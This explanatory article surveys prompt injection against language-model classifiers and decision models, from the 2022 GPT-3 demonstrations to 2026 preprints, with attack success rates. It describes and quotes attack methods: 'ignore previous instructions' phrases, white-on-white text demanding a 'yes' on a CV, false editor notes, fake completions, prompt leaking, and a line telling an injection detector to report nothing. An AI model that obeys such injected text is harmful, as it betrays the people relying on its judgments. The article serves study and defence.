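# Instructions hidden in the input: how injected text redirects prompted classifiers and content moderators

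## What is a prompted classifier, and how can the text it judges redirect it?

Text classification is the sorting of texts into a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for emails, sports or business for news stories, and allowed or rule-breaking for comments. For most of the field's history, a developer who wanted a classifier had to train one on labelled examples. With a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, the developer can instead describe the task in ordinary language. A prompted classifier is a general language model that sorts texts by following such a description, with no training on that particular task.

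The model receives its task description and the material it judges together, as text. Whoever writes the material can therefore include words meant to influence the verdict, such as a claim that the text has already passed review, and the model may return the label those words suggest. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### From next word to label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To turn the model into a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that ends where a label should follow, then compares the probabilities of the permitted labels. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes this procedure for multiple-choice tasks. For yes-or-no tasks, the paper uses meaningful names for the options, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and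 0.

The same paper sorts prompts by how many worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt typically has between 10 and 100, as many as fit in the text the model can take at once. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

A layout from 2026 comes from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, a preprint without peer review. To sort news stories with two general language models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, they sent a short system message telling the model that it was a decision function inside a program. Then came the article, a question about its topic, four options lettered A to D, and an instruction to reply with exactly one letter. Their program looked up the log-probability $\ell_k$ that the model gave to each letter $k$ and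 rescaled the four values so that they summed to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose the letters A to D have raw probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 goes to tokens that are not options. Dividing the four letters' probabilities by their sum, 0.96, gives A a probability of about 0.63, and the program files the article under A. Some companies now sell this as a typed decision model, which takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers and returns a probability for each answer.

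The older method produces a fine-tuned classifier, a model whose weights a developer has trained further on labelled examples of one task. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, with a new set for every task, and the model may learn to rely on accidental features of the training data. The advantage of fine-tuning is accuracy. In 2020, the paper listed weaker results than the best fine-tuned models as the main drawback of few-shot prompting. Prompting has since become good enough for many jobs. Given a one-line question and four short option descriptions, the three commercially served models that Yao and colleagues tested assigned 84 to 89% of 200 news articles to the right topic.

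Developers like prompting because it saves labour. A moderation team can change its definition of harassment by editing a paragraph, and the new rule applies to the next post, whereas a team with a fine-tuned classifier has to relabel data and train again. Many fine-tuned classifiers are also fixed-label classifiers, meaning their task and labels are encoded in the weights and never appear in the input. This removes one way for injected text to redirect them, though perhaps not every way.

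### One stream of tokens

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write the arrangement down compactly. Let $s$ be the developer's instruction, $x$ the data and $f$ the model. The application joins the two strings end to end, an operation they write as $\oplus$, and returns

$$f(s \oplus x).$$

For a spam filter, $s$ is a sentence telling the model to answer "spam" or "non-spam", and $x$ is a social media post. An attacker who writes the post can replace $x$ with an altered version $\tilde{x}$, and the model then computes $f(s \oplus \tilde{x})$. Once the application has joined the strings, they are separated only by tokens such as a line break, a heading or quotation marks, which the attacker can also type.

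Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which has largely been fixed. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and in an SQL injection an attacker types database commands into, say, a field on a web page, so that the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model has no such separation inside it, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to favour the instructions, or mark the data as data, but David C regards these measures as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish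 the two, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. His argument concerns whether injection can be ruled out, and only experiments can show how often it succeeds.

A model's instruction channel is the part of its input that tells it what task to do. In a prompted classifier, this channel shares an input stream with the text being judged. Yao and colleagues placed the article between the system message and the question, so an attacker's words reach the model before the developer's statement of the task.

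### A sports article filed as world news

Yao and colleagues sent a sports article to gpt-6-luna, a typed decision model that OpenAI sells, and asked it to classify the topic as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The model returned Sports with a probability of 1.00. They then sent the article again with one line added at the end, styled as a system notice, which claimed that editors had verified the category as world news. The model returned World at 0.80 and Sports at 0.20.

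The extra line changed the odds between Sports and World by a factor of several hundred, although the sports reporting itself was unchanged. A printed value of 1.00 means at least 0.995, so on the clean article the model favoured Sports over World by at least 199 to 1. With the extra line, it favoured World by 4 to 1.

The experimenters also asked the model a yes-or-no question about whichever label it had chosen. The model gave "yes" a probability of 1.00 when asked whether the clean article was about sports, and 0.99 when asked whether the altered one was about world news. A program that double-checked its classifier with this question would have confirmed the wrong answer. It would also have had no explanation to inspect, since the model returns only labels and probabilities.

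The added line is a false statement about the article, not an order. In a newsroom's own database, the same statement might be true and useful. A human sorter who found it typed at the foot of a submitted article would probably wonder who had put it there. The model receives no information about who added it, because the line arrives in the same input as the match report.

### What the author of the text can and cannot do

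The attacker here is whoever wrote the judged text, such as a spammer, a job applicant, or the owner of a web page. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can put any words into the data but cannot change the developer's instruction or tamper with the model. In their experiments, the attacker knows that the application uses a model, but not which one or how the prompt is worded. In their running example, a hiring manager has a model check whether a CV shows at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a machine learning library, and answer yes or no. The applicant appends "ignore previous instructions" and a demand for the answer yes. Printed in white on a white page, the words are invisible to a human reader but survive the conversion from PDF to text. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text arrives through content the model processes and not through the request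 of the user, who in this case is the hiring manager and the victim of the attack.

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, another preprint, tie the attacker's hands more tightly still. They study Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, in the role of choosing an agent's next action. The attacker may edit one slot in the latest piece of outside content. The user's request, the earlier actions, and the names, descriptions and order of the available choices all stay fixed. If $A$ is the set of allowed answers and $s$ the state the model receives, the attack replaces $s$ with $s'$, and so changes

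$$p(a \mid s, A) \quad \text{to} \quad p(a \mid s', A).$$

The list $A$ is the same on both sides, so the model cannot return anything outside it, but the attacker can still push the model towards the wrong entry. In one experiment, the attacker can also see the returned probabilities and use them to revise the text, which makes the attack adaptive.

Someone attacking a classifier usually wants one particular label, as a spammer wants "non-spam". Liu and colleagues also allow for attacks that make the spam filter drop its task and do another, such as summarizing a long document. This is called goal hijacking, and it is comparatively easy to notice in a classifier because a program can reject any answer that is not on its list of labels. Yao and colleagues point out that such a check does not catch the attacks they study, because they all produce valid labels.

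People often confuse injection with jailbreaking. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024), separates the two by their targets. A jailbreak tries to get past a model's safety training so that it produces content its maker forbids, such as instructions for a crime. An injection uses untrusted input to override the instructions that a developer put into the prompt. The difference matters for defence. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse to output "non-spam", because the label itself is harmless. Also, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot normally wants the output for himself, whereas redirecting a classifier harms the person who relies on it.

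Injected text is harder to separate from ordinary adversarial rewording. Spammers have long misspelled words and swapped in synonyms to get past filters. Such rewording changes the evidence a classifier weighs, and it can work even on a classifier that takes no instructions. Injected text leaves that evidence unchanged and adds words about the verdict. But the false editors' note in the sports example works partly as evidence, and one of the texts Yao and colleagues tried is just a hashtag naming the wrong topic, which many readers would take for ordinary metadata. Yao and colleagues count outcomes regardless of mechanism, so they don't have to classify such cases.

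### Counting hijacks

A hijack is a case in which injected text moves the answer to the label the attacker chose. Establishing one takes two calls to the model, one on the clean text and one on the altered text. Write $y_i$ for the label of input $i$ when clean, $\tilde{y}_i$ for its label with the injected text, and $t_i$ for the attacker's target. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } y_i \neq t_i \text{ and } \tilde{y}_i = t_i}{\text{number of inputs with } y_i \neq t_i}.$$

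The condition $y_i \neq t_i$ removes inputs that already had the attacker's label. Suppose attackers want a filter to label 100 spam posts "non-spam". Without any attack, the filter mislabels 20 of them as "non-spam". With injected text added to all 100, it labels 50 "non-spam", including the original 20. Counting all 50 as successes gives a rate of 50%, but the original 20 would have passed anyway. The attack changed the labels of 30 of the other 80 posts, so its success rate is 37.5%. If the injected text had been gibberish with no effect, counting every "non-spam" label as a success would still have given a rate of 20%.

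Studies handle this in different ways. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, divides by all contaminated inputs and also reports a "no attack" rate, which is how often the model meets the attacker's goal without an injection. On its paper-review task, that rate is 3%. Liu and colleagues choose their test cases by the correct answer, so when the attacker wants "non-spam", they use only messages that are spam. This removes most of the problem, but not the messages that the model misjudges on its own, like the 20 above. Yao and colleagues condition on the model's answer to the input without the injection, which deals with those messages too.

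They tested gpt-6-luna on 200 articles, giving each a wrong topic as its target and making 15 attacked versions of each, from five kinds of injected text in three positions. The model chose the target for 13 articles without any attack, and excluding these left 187 articles and 2,805 attacked calls. Of those calls, 685 (24%) were hijacks, but 174 of the 187 articles (93%) were hijacked in at least one of their 15 versions. The 24% rate fits an author who submits once with a text picked at random from the 15, and the 93% rate fits an author who can keep resubmitting until something works.

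Because models do not always return the same answer twice, researchers must also choose how to count successful attacks. Wu and Lim call Jev five times on each of 510 cases. Under one plain form of attack, the model picked the attacker's target in 51 of 2,550 calls, or 2.0%. If an attack counts only when at least three of the five calls pick the target, it succeeds in 11 cases, or 2.2%. They also record how far the target's probability rises when the verdict does not change. A rise from 0.05 to 0.40 is not a hijack, but an attacker who can see the scores can learn from it that the wording is worth developing.

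## What did the first goal-hijacking experiments show?

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, gave GPT-3 a sentence to translate from English into French. The sentence included instructions to ignore the directions above it and output a mocking phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model and that it must not follow them. GPT-3 still output the phrase.

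The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the trick the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), naming it after SQL injection. He considered it a security problem rather than a curiosity because developers were already building products that pasted users' text into a prewritten GPT-3 prompt. He hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would accept the instruction and the data as separate parameters, as databases do. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such fields, and that text in the data field could still redirect it. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such a separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language models of the time.

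Other people tried fixes within days. Goodside proposed putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks, in a fixed data format. Brian Mastenbrook got around this with an input containing a finished translation followed by a new instruction, which made the original task appear complete.

One of Willison's examples, from Marco Buono, is an attack on a prompted classifier. Buono's prompt defined prompt injection, showed a log of another model's work, and asked whether an injection had taken place. The log showed an injection that had hijacked a translation, but it also contained a sentence asking any injection detector to report that nothing had happened. The model answered that no injection had taken place.

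On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. With the same attack, users got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. The next day, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection.

These were all single cases, published because they worked. They showed that injected text could redirect GPT-3, mostly in free-text tasks, but not how often it did so.

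### Branch and colleagues: changing a classification

Researchers at Preamble, a Californian company, had found the flaw in classification some months earlier and kept it private. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 after discovering the problem "with classification tasks" on text-davinci-002, then the most capable version of GPT-3. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble published its account on 22 September, after posts by Goodside and Willison had made the problem widely known.

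Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Preamble, turned the discovery into an experiment in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. They wrote 40 classification prompts by hand. They injected an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and classify a named item as something else, a "distraction" with a clearly different meaning. They tested the prompts on text-davinci-002 and on three smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. These three classified items by filling in a blank.

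Annotators compared each model's answers before and after the injection and marked whether the meaning had changed. Branch and colleagues report an "injection accuracy" of 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. These rates don't exactly measure hijacking, because the annotators weren't looking specifically for the planted word, and some of the changed answers may have moved to a third label.

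They report no comparable rate for GPT-3, the model that had prompted the research, but they show a screenshot in which the attacker's class scores nearly 14 percentage points higher than the correct one. Later summaries obscure this difference. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, describes the paper as showing, on 40 examples each, that all four models are susceptible.

The figures for the three smaller models are also hard to interpret. BERT and its relatives were not trained to follow instructions. They fill a blank with a word that suits the surrounding text, and putting the distraction next to the item probably makes that word more likely, whether or not it is phrased as a command. The experiment did not test the same word without the command, which would have helped to show whether the models were following the command or only responding to the nearby word.

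Branch and colleagues also tested whether the similarity scores developers often use to compare two outputs would detect the attack. One of these scores, the normalised Levenshtein distance, measures how many edits are needed to turn one text into the other, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For BERT, the average distance was 0.37 when they compared only the classified words and 0.014 when they compared whole sequences. Changing one word can reverse a verdict while leaving the rest of the output unchanged, so a check on the whole sequence would show almost no difference.

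Branch and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models for the task, so their experiment gives no direct evidence about classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Perez and Ribeiro: assembling attacks from parts

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), a paper for a machine learning safety workshop, reported the first systematic success rates for prompt injection against GPT-3 in November 2022. It also introduced the term goal hijacking for attacks that make a model print a string of the attacker's choice, and paired it with prompt leaking, which makes a model reveal the developer's instructions. Later writers broadened goal hijacking to cover any case in which the model drops its task for the attacker's. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists "prompt divergence" as another name for it.

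Perez and Ribeiro's software, PromptInject, assembled each attack from interchangeable parts: a command to ignore the earlier instructions, a separator between the user's apparent input and that command, and a "rogue string" that the model was supposed to print. It inserted each attack into 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, covering tasks such as grammar correction. An attack succeeded if the model printed the rogue string. They could then vary one part at a time and see how the success rate changed.

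The wording of the command mattered a little. Asking the model to "print" the string worked in 43.6% of attempts, compared with 35.7% for "say", and capital letters did not help. The separator mattered more. Adding one of ten characters raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.6%, though doubling its length to twenty brought no further gain. The standard deviations for these settings were under four percentage points, so the separator's effect is much larger than the noise.

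Perez and Ribeiro also compared three rogue strings on the same model. Attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time with a sentence expressing hatred of humans, 49.3% with a call to kill them, and 70.0% with a harmless string. Whatever training made GPT-3 less likely to print violent text gave less protection when the text was harmless. This is a concern for classifiers, where the attacker wants a word like "non-spam", although they did not test labels.

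The choice of model made the largest difference. The smallest version of GPT-3, text-ada-001, printed the string in 13.8% of attempts, text-davinci-001 in 30.5%, and its successor text-davinci-002 in 58.6%. Larger models were not always easier to redirect, since text-babbage-001 was more susceptible than the larger text-curie-001.

Prompt leaking was harder than goal hijacking and much more sensitive to wording. A plain request to print the instructions worked in 2.9% of attempts, and a request to spell-check them instead of doing the original task worked in 23.6%. GPT-3 chose its words partly at random, so somebody whose attempt failed could send the same text again. Perez and Ribeiro stressed that none of this required technical skill.

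These findings are about free text, whatever the application was for, so the 58.6% chance of printing a rogue string can't be taken as the chance of changing a label.

### Greshake and colleagues: the attacker leaves the conversation

In Perez and Ribeiro's experiments, as in the translation demonstrations, the attacker is the user, who types into the application and reads the reply. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* for attacks in which the user is the victim, and the term is still used.

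They tested on a search assistant they had built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, they placed a short injection in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tied a second one to a particular search query, so the attack had two stages. In another, they encoded the injected text so that a human reader would see only a string of letters and digits, and the attack still succeeded. These were also demonstrations, reported without success rates.

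In one of the first experiments, Greshake and colleagues put an injection into an image to try to make LLaVA, a model that takes pictures as well as text, misclassify the picture. Researchers had been fooling image classifiers for years by altering pixels to mislead the visual part of the system, but this injection targeted the language model behind it. Greshake and colleagues believed it was the first example of its kind.

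Injection attacks on classifiers are usually indirect. For example, the company running a spam filter writes the prompt, and the spammer never sees a reply.

### Liu and colleagues: one framework for all the attacks

By late 2023 the literature consisted mostly of case studies, which used different tasks and different ideas of success. Liu and colleagues, whose notation for the prompt appeared above, wanted to put the attacks on a common scale. They describe every attack as a contest between two tasks. The target task is the developer's, with an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The injected task is the attacker's, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ is any method for combining these into the altered data that the model receives:

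$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e).$$

The naive attack just joins the three pieces, $\tilde{x} = x^t \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$. In the CV example, $x^t$ is the applicant's CV, $s^e$ is the word "print" and $x^e$ is "yes". The other attacks insert something before the injected task:

- Escape characters: a line break or similar mark, meant to suggest that a new context has begun.
- Context ignoring: the familiar request to ignore previous instructions.
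- Fake completion: an invented answer to the target task, so that the task appears finished. Mastenbrook's translation trick from 2022 belongs here.
- Combined: all three together.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports on a worldwide competition in attacking language models and uses similar terms. Its "simple instruction attack" corresponds to the naive attack, and it also includes a "context ignoring attack". But its examples make the model output a fixed phrase, so they belong with the free-text findings.

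Liu and colleagues ran the attacks on ten models and seven tasks. The five classification tasks were spam detection, hate speech detection, sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate sentences, and natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The other two, grammar correction and summarization, produce free text. Each task served as both the target task and the injected task, giving 49 combinations, and the experimenters sampled 100 pairs of texts for each. With GPT-4, they put the developer's instruction in the system message and the data in the user's message, so the injected text was in a part of the input that the model's maker had marked as coming from someone other than the developer.

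The experimenters' main measure, the attack success value, is the model's score on the injected task while under attack. If that task is sentiment analysis, the value is the share of replies that give the correct sentiment of the attacker's text. This differs from the attack success rate defined earlier. The value also has a ceiling, because a model cannot be expected to do the injected task better under attack than when asked directly. When an attack makes GPT-4 write summaries instead of detecting spam, the value is only 0.41. But GPT-4 also scores 0.41 on those summaries without an attack, on the experimenters' word-overlap measure, so the hijack was about as complete as it could be.

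Averaged over all 49 combinations on GPT-4, the naive attack, which simply states the new task, scored 0.62. Context ignoring, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, scored 0.65, and escape characters scored 0.66. Fake completion, which tells the model that its old task is already done, scored 0.70. The combined attack averaged about 0.75.

### What happened when the target was a classifier

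Most of the 49 combinations are goal hijacking in the broad sense, which a spam filter would catch by checking the output against its list of allowed labels. The five combinations that use the same classification task as both target and injected task come closest to a hijacked verdict. For spam and hate speech, Liu and colleagues always used an offending message as the target and an innocent one as the injected text, as a real attacker would. For the other three tasks, they picked pairs with opposite correct labels.

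The scores below are for the combined attack on five of the ten models. Each score is the percentage of replies that gave the label belonging to the attacker's text.

| Task | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Vicuna-33b | Llama-2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95 | 90 | 72 | 8 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 72 | 74 | 33 | 26 | 54 |
| Sentiment | 97 | 94 | 98 | 80 | 94 |
| Inference | 90 | 85 | 64 | 58 | 54 |
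| Duplicate sentences | 77 | 78 | 60 | 47 | 55 |

GPT-4, then the strongest model in the test, labeled spam messages with the attack attached as "not spam" 95% of the time. The attack also easily changed sentiment labels on every model in the table.

A second measure, the matching rate, suggests that the two very low spam scores are not signs of resistance. It is the share of replies under attack that agree with the model's reply to the attacker's text alone. For spam on Llama-2-13b-chat, the matching rate was 58%, although only 4% of replies were "not spam". Both figures can be true only if the model, asked directly, called more than half of the innocent messages spam. It was often judging the second message, as the attacker wanted, but wrongly calling it spam, which happened to suit the filter's owner. When the injected task was sentiment analysis, the same spam filter instead returned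 the correct sentiment 89% of the time.

The scores also count target texts that the model misjudges without any attack. GPT-4 got 73% of duplicate-sentence questions right when it wasn't attacked, so about a quarter of its replies might have counted as successes anyway. Its accuracy on sentiment was 96%, so few replies would have counted that way. The 97 in the sentiment row is therefore much better evidence of hijacking than the 77 in the duplicates row.

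In the same-task cases, the attacker never names the label he wants. He adds an instruction to classify, followed by a second text, and relies on the model to judge that text instead of the original. The CV example, where the applicant demands the answer "yes", and the false editors' note that moved a sports article to world news use a different kind of attack. A high score in the table therefore shows that a model will readily switch to a new item, but not how often it would have accepted a bare claim that a spam message was safe.

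Liu and colleagues found that adding worked examples of the proper task to the developer's instruction did little to protect the model. The combined attack worked about as well however many examples they included. Its average success score was 0.62 across all ten models and 49 task combinations, and it tended to be higher for larger models.

These experiments are now mostly a record of older systems. OpenAI has replaced the GPT-3 family, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4, and Google has moved from PaLM 2 and Bard to its Gemini models. Anyone can still download Llama 2, Vicuna, BERT and RoBERTa, but a developer choosing a general model for a prompted classifier in 2026 would have little reason to pick Llama 2 or Vicuna. BERT and RoBERTa remain common starting points for fine-tuned classifiers, a use that Branch and colleagues deliberately left out. The difference between the 24% that Yao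 and colleagues measured on gpt-6-luna and the 95% for spam on GPT-4 does not measure progress, because the two studies used different texts, tasks and denominators.

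## How often can classifiers of 2026 be redirected, and by what kind of text?

Five preprints from autumn 2026, none peer reviewed, report attempts to redirect current models with injected text. Success rates ranged from under 2% to 99%, and much of that spread appears even on a single model. Nearly all the systems attacked were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer.

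### Typed decision models

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes the three kinds of question that TypeSafe AI's model Jev takes. For a yes-or-no question, Jev returns the probability of "yes", and the program using it usually treats anything above 0.5 as a yes. For a choice question, it returns one of the named options and a probability for each option. For a score question, it returns a value on a scale with a fixed number of levels, and the program takes the nearest level. A customer-support desk might use the three to decide whether to escalate a ticket, which team should have it, and how urgent it is.

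OpenAI serves gpt-6-luna through its Decisions API, which was still a public beta in October 2026. Developers can also download smaller models of this kind, with roughly two to four billion parameters, and run them on their own machines.

TypeSafe AI advertises Jev as "type-safe by construction" because it can only return an answer from the supplied list. This restriction rules out goal hijacking of the kind Perez and Ribeiro studied. But Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *JevBreak* that people often mistake it for a limit on the attacker's influence over the decision. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor owned by Anaconda, so they have a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

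One of their examples comes from a secret scanner, a tool that searches published code for passwords and access keys left there by mistake. The scanner had flagged a real key. For each of seven models, Birur and colleagues needed between 15 and 18 queries to find a sentence that changed the verdict to "placeholder or test" when added to the code excerpt, with the code and key left unchanged. Version 1.13 of Jev gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.84. A program that acts on such answers would have dismissed a live key, and the output would have looked well formed.

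### One prepared text, sent once

The easiest attack is to write a fixed text in advance and submit it once. Yao and colleagues, whose experiment on gpt-6-luna appeared above, ran the same 200 news articles through five systems. These were gpt-6-luna; Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, the two general language models that answer with an option letter; open-bosun, a small typed decision model that anyone can download; and a classifier built on natural language inference. The five kinds of injected text were an order to ignore previous instructions, a false editors' note, a label in a machine-readable format, a hashtag, and a notice claiming that the article was part of a test.

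Across all the attacked versions, between 15% and 54% of eligible calls ended in a hijack, depending on the system, and Open-bosun had the highest rate. Eligible calls again exclude articles that already had the attacker's label. None of the prompts told the model to disregard instructions inside the article, so these rates are for undefended classifiers.

Birur and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks. They took 240 records from 16 tasks in areas such as customer support, finance, law and software engineering, with between two and nine permitted answers. They made each wrong answer a separate target, so a question with six options gave five attacks. This produced 990 pairs of a record and a target answer. They could add text only to the end of the one field that an outsider would plausibly write, and they counted only pairs where the model had been right before the attack.

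The nine fixed texts were three kinds of message, each written plainly, in base64 (an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits), and with invisible characters between the letters. Averaged over all nine, the attack succeeded on 6% of pairs for Jev 1.14, 21% for gpt-6-luna and 33% for GLiNER2.5, the weakest of the seven. That average understates how well the plain versions worked, since the base64 versions succeeded on only 0.6% to 8.8% of pairs. An attack on a decision model works through the meaning of the text, so a disguise that hides the meaning also removes the effect, even though disguising words helps spammers get past keyword filters.

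In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 9,716 injections, made from 1,232 samples, on six models. The tasks included judging sentiment, spam, product relevance and the direction of market prices. The four injected texts were an order to select the attacker's answer, a request to check that the answer matched the attacker's, the same request as a bracketed note, and the attacker's answer repeated alone over several lines. The researchers put each text either after the material to be judged or after the question. Only the first placement resembles an attack by the author of the material, who normally cannot edit the question. With that placement, at least one of the four texts produced the attacker's answer on 12% of samples for Liquid D1, the most resistant model, 42% for Jev and 62% for OpenJEV.

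Wu and Lim got a very different result from the same version of Jev. Their 510 cases combine 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against AI agents. In each case an agent has just read outside content, and Jev must choose the agent's next action. The options are usually to finish the task, call the same tool again, or call a tool that serves the attacker. Jev chose the attacker's action, which the injected text asks for, in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%).

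The 1.8% figure is better read as a result for these tasks and texts than as a general fact about Jev. The texts of Lan and colleagues, which are also mostly orders, succeeded more than twenty times as often on the same version. Wang and colleagues already cite the 1.8% as evidence that explicit injection rarely works on the model.

The growing use of language models as judges, for instance in education and peer review, prompted a smaller experiment a year earlier. In *Too Easily Fooled*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, PDF files with one or two trivial questions, such as the value of 1+2. Above the questions was a line, black in some files and white in others, instructing any language model to skip the question and give a specified answer. With a clean file, GPT-4o correctly confirmed that 1+2=3. When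 the line specified "False", it answered "False", whether the line was black or white. None of the models could see the white text in screenshots of two files, so hiding the line this way works only if software extracts the text from the PDF. Four sets of questions are too few to give a useful success rate, and the models are no longer current. But the experiment does show that a model can be misled even on questions it finds easy.

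### Attackers who can try again

An author who can submit a text, see the result and revise it has a better chance of redirecting the classifier, especially if the system also returns probabilities. The size of this advantage varies widely between studies.

Wu and Lim let their attacker try 24 more times per case, choosing from a fixed stock of rewordings based on the returned scores. The highest probability that the attacker's action reached during the search rose on average from 0.043 to 0.084. In 18 cases (3.5%), up from 9, Jev chose that action in at least three of five fresh calls. In 14 of those 18, the attacker wanted the agent to dispatch emergency services. Because of this clustering, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 10%.

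Birur and colleagues allowed up to 256 calls per pair and had another language model write text to suit each record, such as a reference to a contract reviewer for a claim about a contract clause. The success rate on initially correct decisions rose to 32% for Jev 1.14, 37% for Jev 1.13, 88% for gpt-6-luna and 99% for GLiNER2.5. A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 calls, depending on the model, and cost between 0.2 and 2 US cents. The whole campaign against seven models cost about $32. Sixty calls spread over a day would probably not look unusual to the operator.

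The gain over fixed texts combines the effects of tailored wording, extra tries and the returned probabilities, which Birur and colleagues did not test separately. Their results hint that the probabilities can help. Some models return 0.00 for an implausible target answer, so the attacker cannot see small improvements. When that happened and another answer had a probability of 0.99 or more, attacks on Jev 1.13 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 62% otherwise. This made no difference to success against gpt-6-luna.

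On the news articles, searching for effective wording hardly mattered for the strongest systems. Yao and colleagues tested combinations of handwritten phrases on 20 articles, then used the best one on 110 others, where it hijacked between 89% and 100% of eligible calls. But on the three systems that companies serve over the internet, gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, a note they had written without querying any model did almost as well. An attacker who guesses good wording therefore needs no feedback, and the same wording works on articles it was never tried on. Each text in Birur and colleagues' study was specific to one record and one target, and they did not test whether any of the texts worked elsewhere.

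In a harder test by Wang and colleagues, the attacker could add up to ten short comments to a record, each labelled for the model as an external comment, and query the model up to 100 times. The attacker could use the comments only to argue, by stressing one detail or proposing a different reading of the question, and not to give orders, claim authority or state any new fact about the case. A separate language model, which did not know the correct answer, rejected comments that broke these rules. In one case, the record was a sarcastic review that called a film "best enjoyed by frat boys". Two comments presented the phrase as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral.

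Wang and colleagues' attack, which uses comments that add no new facts, flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions on three benchmarks, and 47 to 67% of those of five other models. They restricted the comments because they think earlier attacks leave it unclear whether the model erred. If someone adds an invented fact that would, if true, justify another verdict, changing the verdict may be a reasonable response to the record. They found new facts in 99 of the 125 successes of JevOut, an earlier attack that inserts natural-sounding sentences. Counting only the successes without new facts, their own method did 2.8 times as well as JevOut. The restriction comes with a looser definition of success, under which any wrong answer counts. On questions with more than two answers, not every success is therefore a hijack in the sense of moving the answer to a label chosen in advance.

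### Why the rates run from under 2% to 99%

The table sets the main results side by side. The last column gives the range over the models in each study.

| Study | What the models decide | What the attacker can do | Counted over | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | An agent's next action; Jev only | Send one fixed request | All 510 cases | 1.8% |
| Wu and Lim | The same | Try 24 rewordings, seeing the scores | All 510 cases | 3.5% |
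| Birur and colleagues | 16 tasks; seven models | Send a fixed text (average of nine) | Pairs first answered correctly | 6–33% |
| Lan and colleagues | 15 groups of tasks; six models | Send four fixed texts (any success counts) | Samples first answered correctly | 12–62% |
| Yao and colleagues | Topic of a news article; five systems | Send a fixed text (15 versions pooled) | Calls whose clean answer was not the target | 15–54% |
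| Wang and colleagues | Three benchmarks; six models | Add ten comments, up to 100 queries | Items first answered correctly; any wrong answer counts | 35–67% |
| Birur and colleagues | 16 tasks; seven models | Tailor the text, up to 256 queries | Pairs first answered correctly | 32–99% |

Much of the difference comes from the task. The tailored attacks of Birur and colleagues succeeded on only 3 to 9% of pairs for Jev when the task was to route complaints or sort contract clauses, but on 83 to 100% of pairs for every model when it was to identify which file a software fix had changed. Birur and colleagues attribute this to how far the evidence settles the answer. A complaint about a mortgage is still recognizable as one after someone adds a line about credit cards, but a bug report may fit several files, so an added line naming one of them doesn't contradict the rest of the report.

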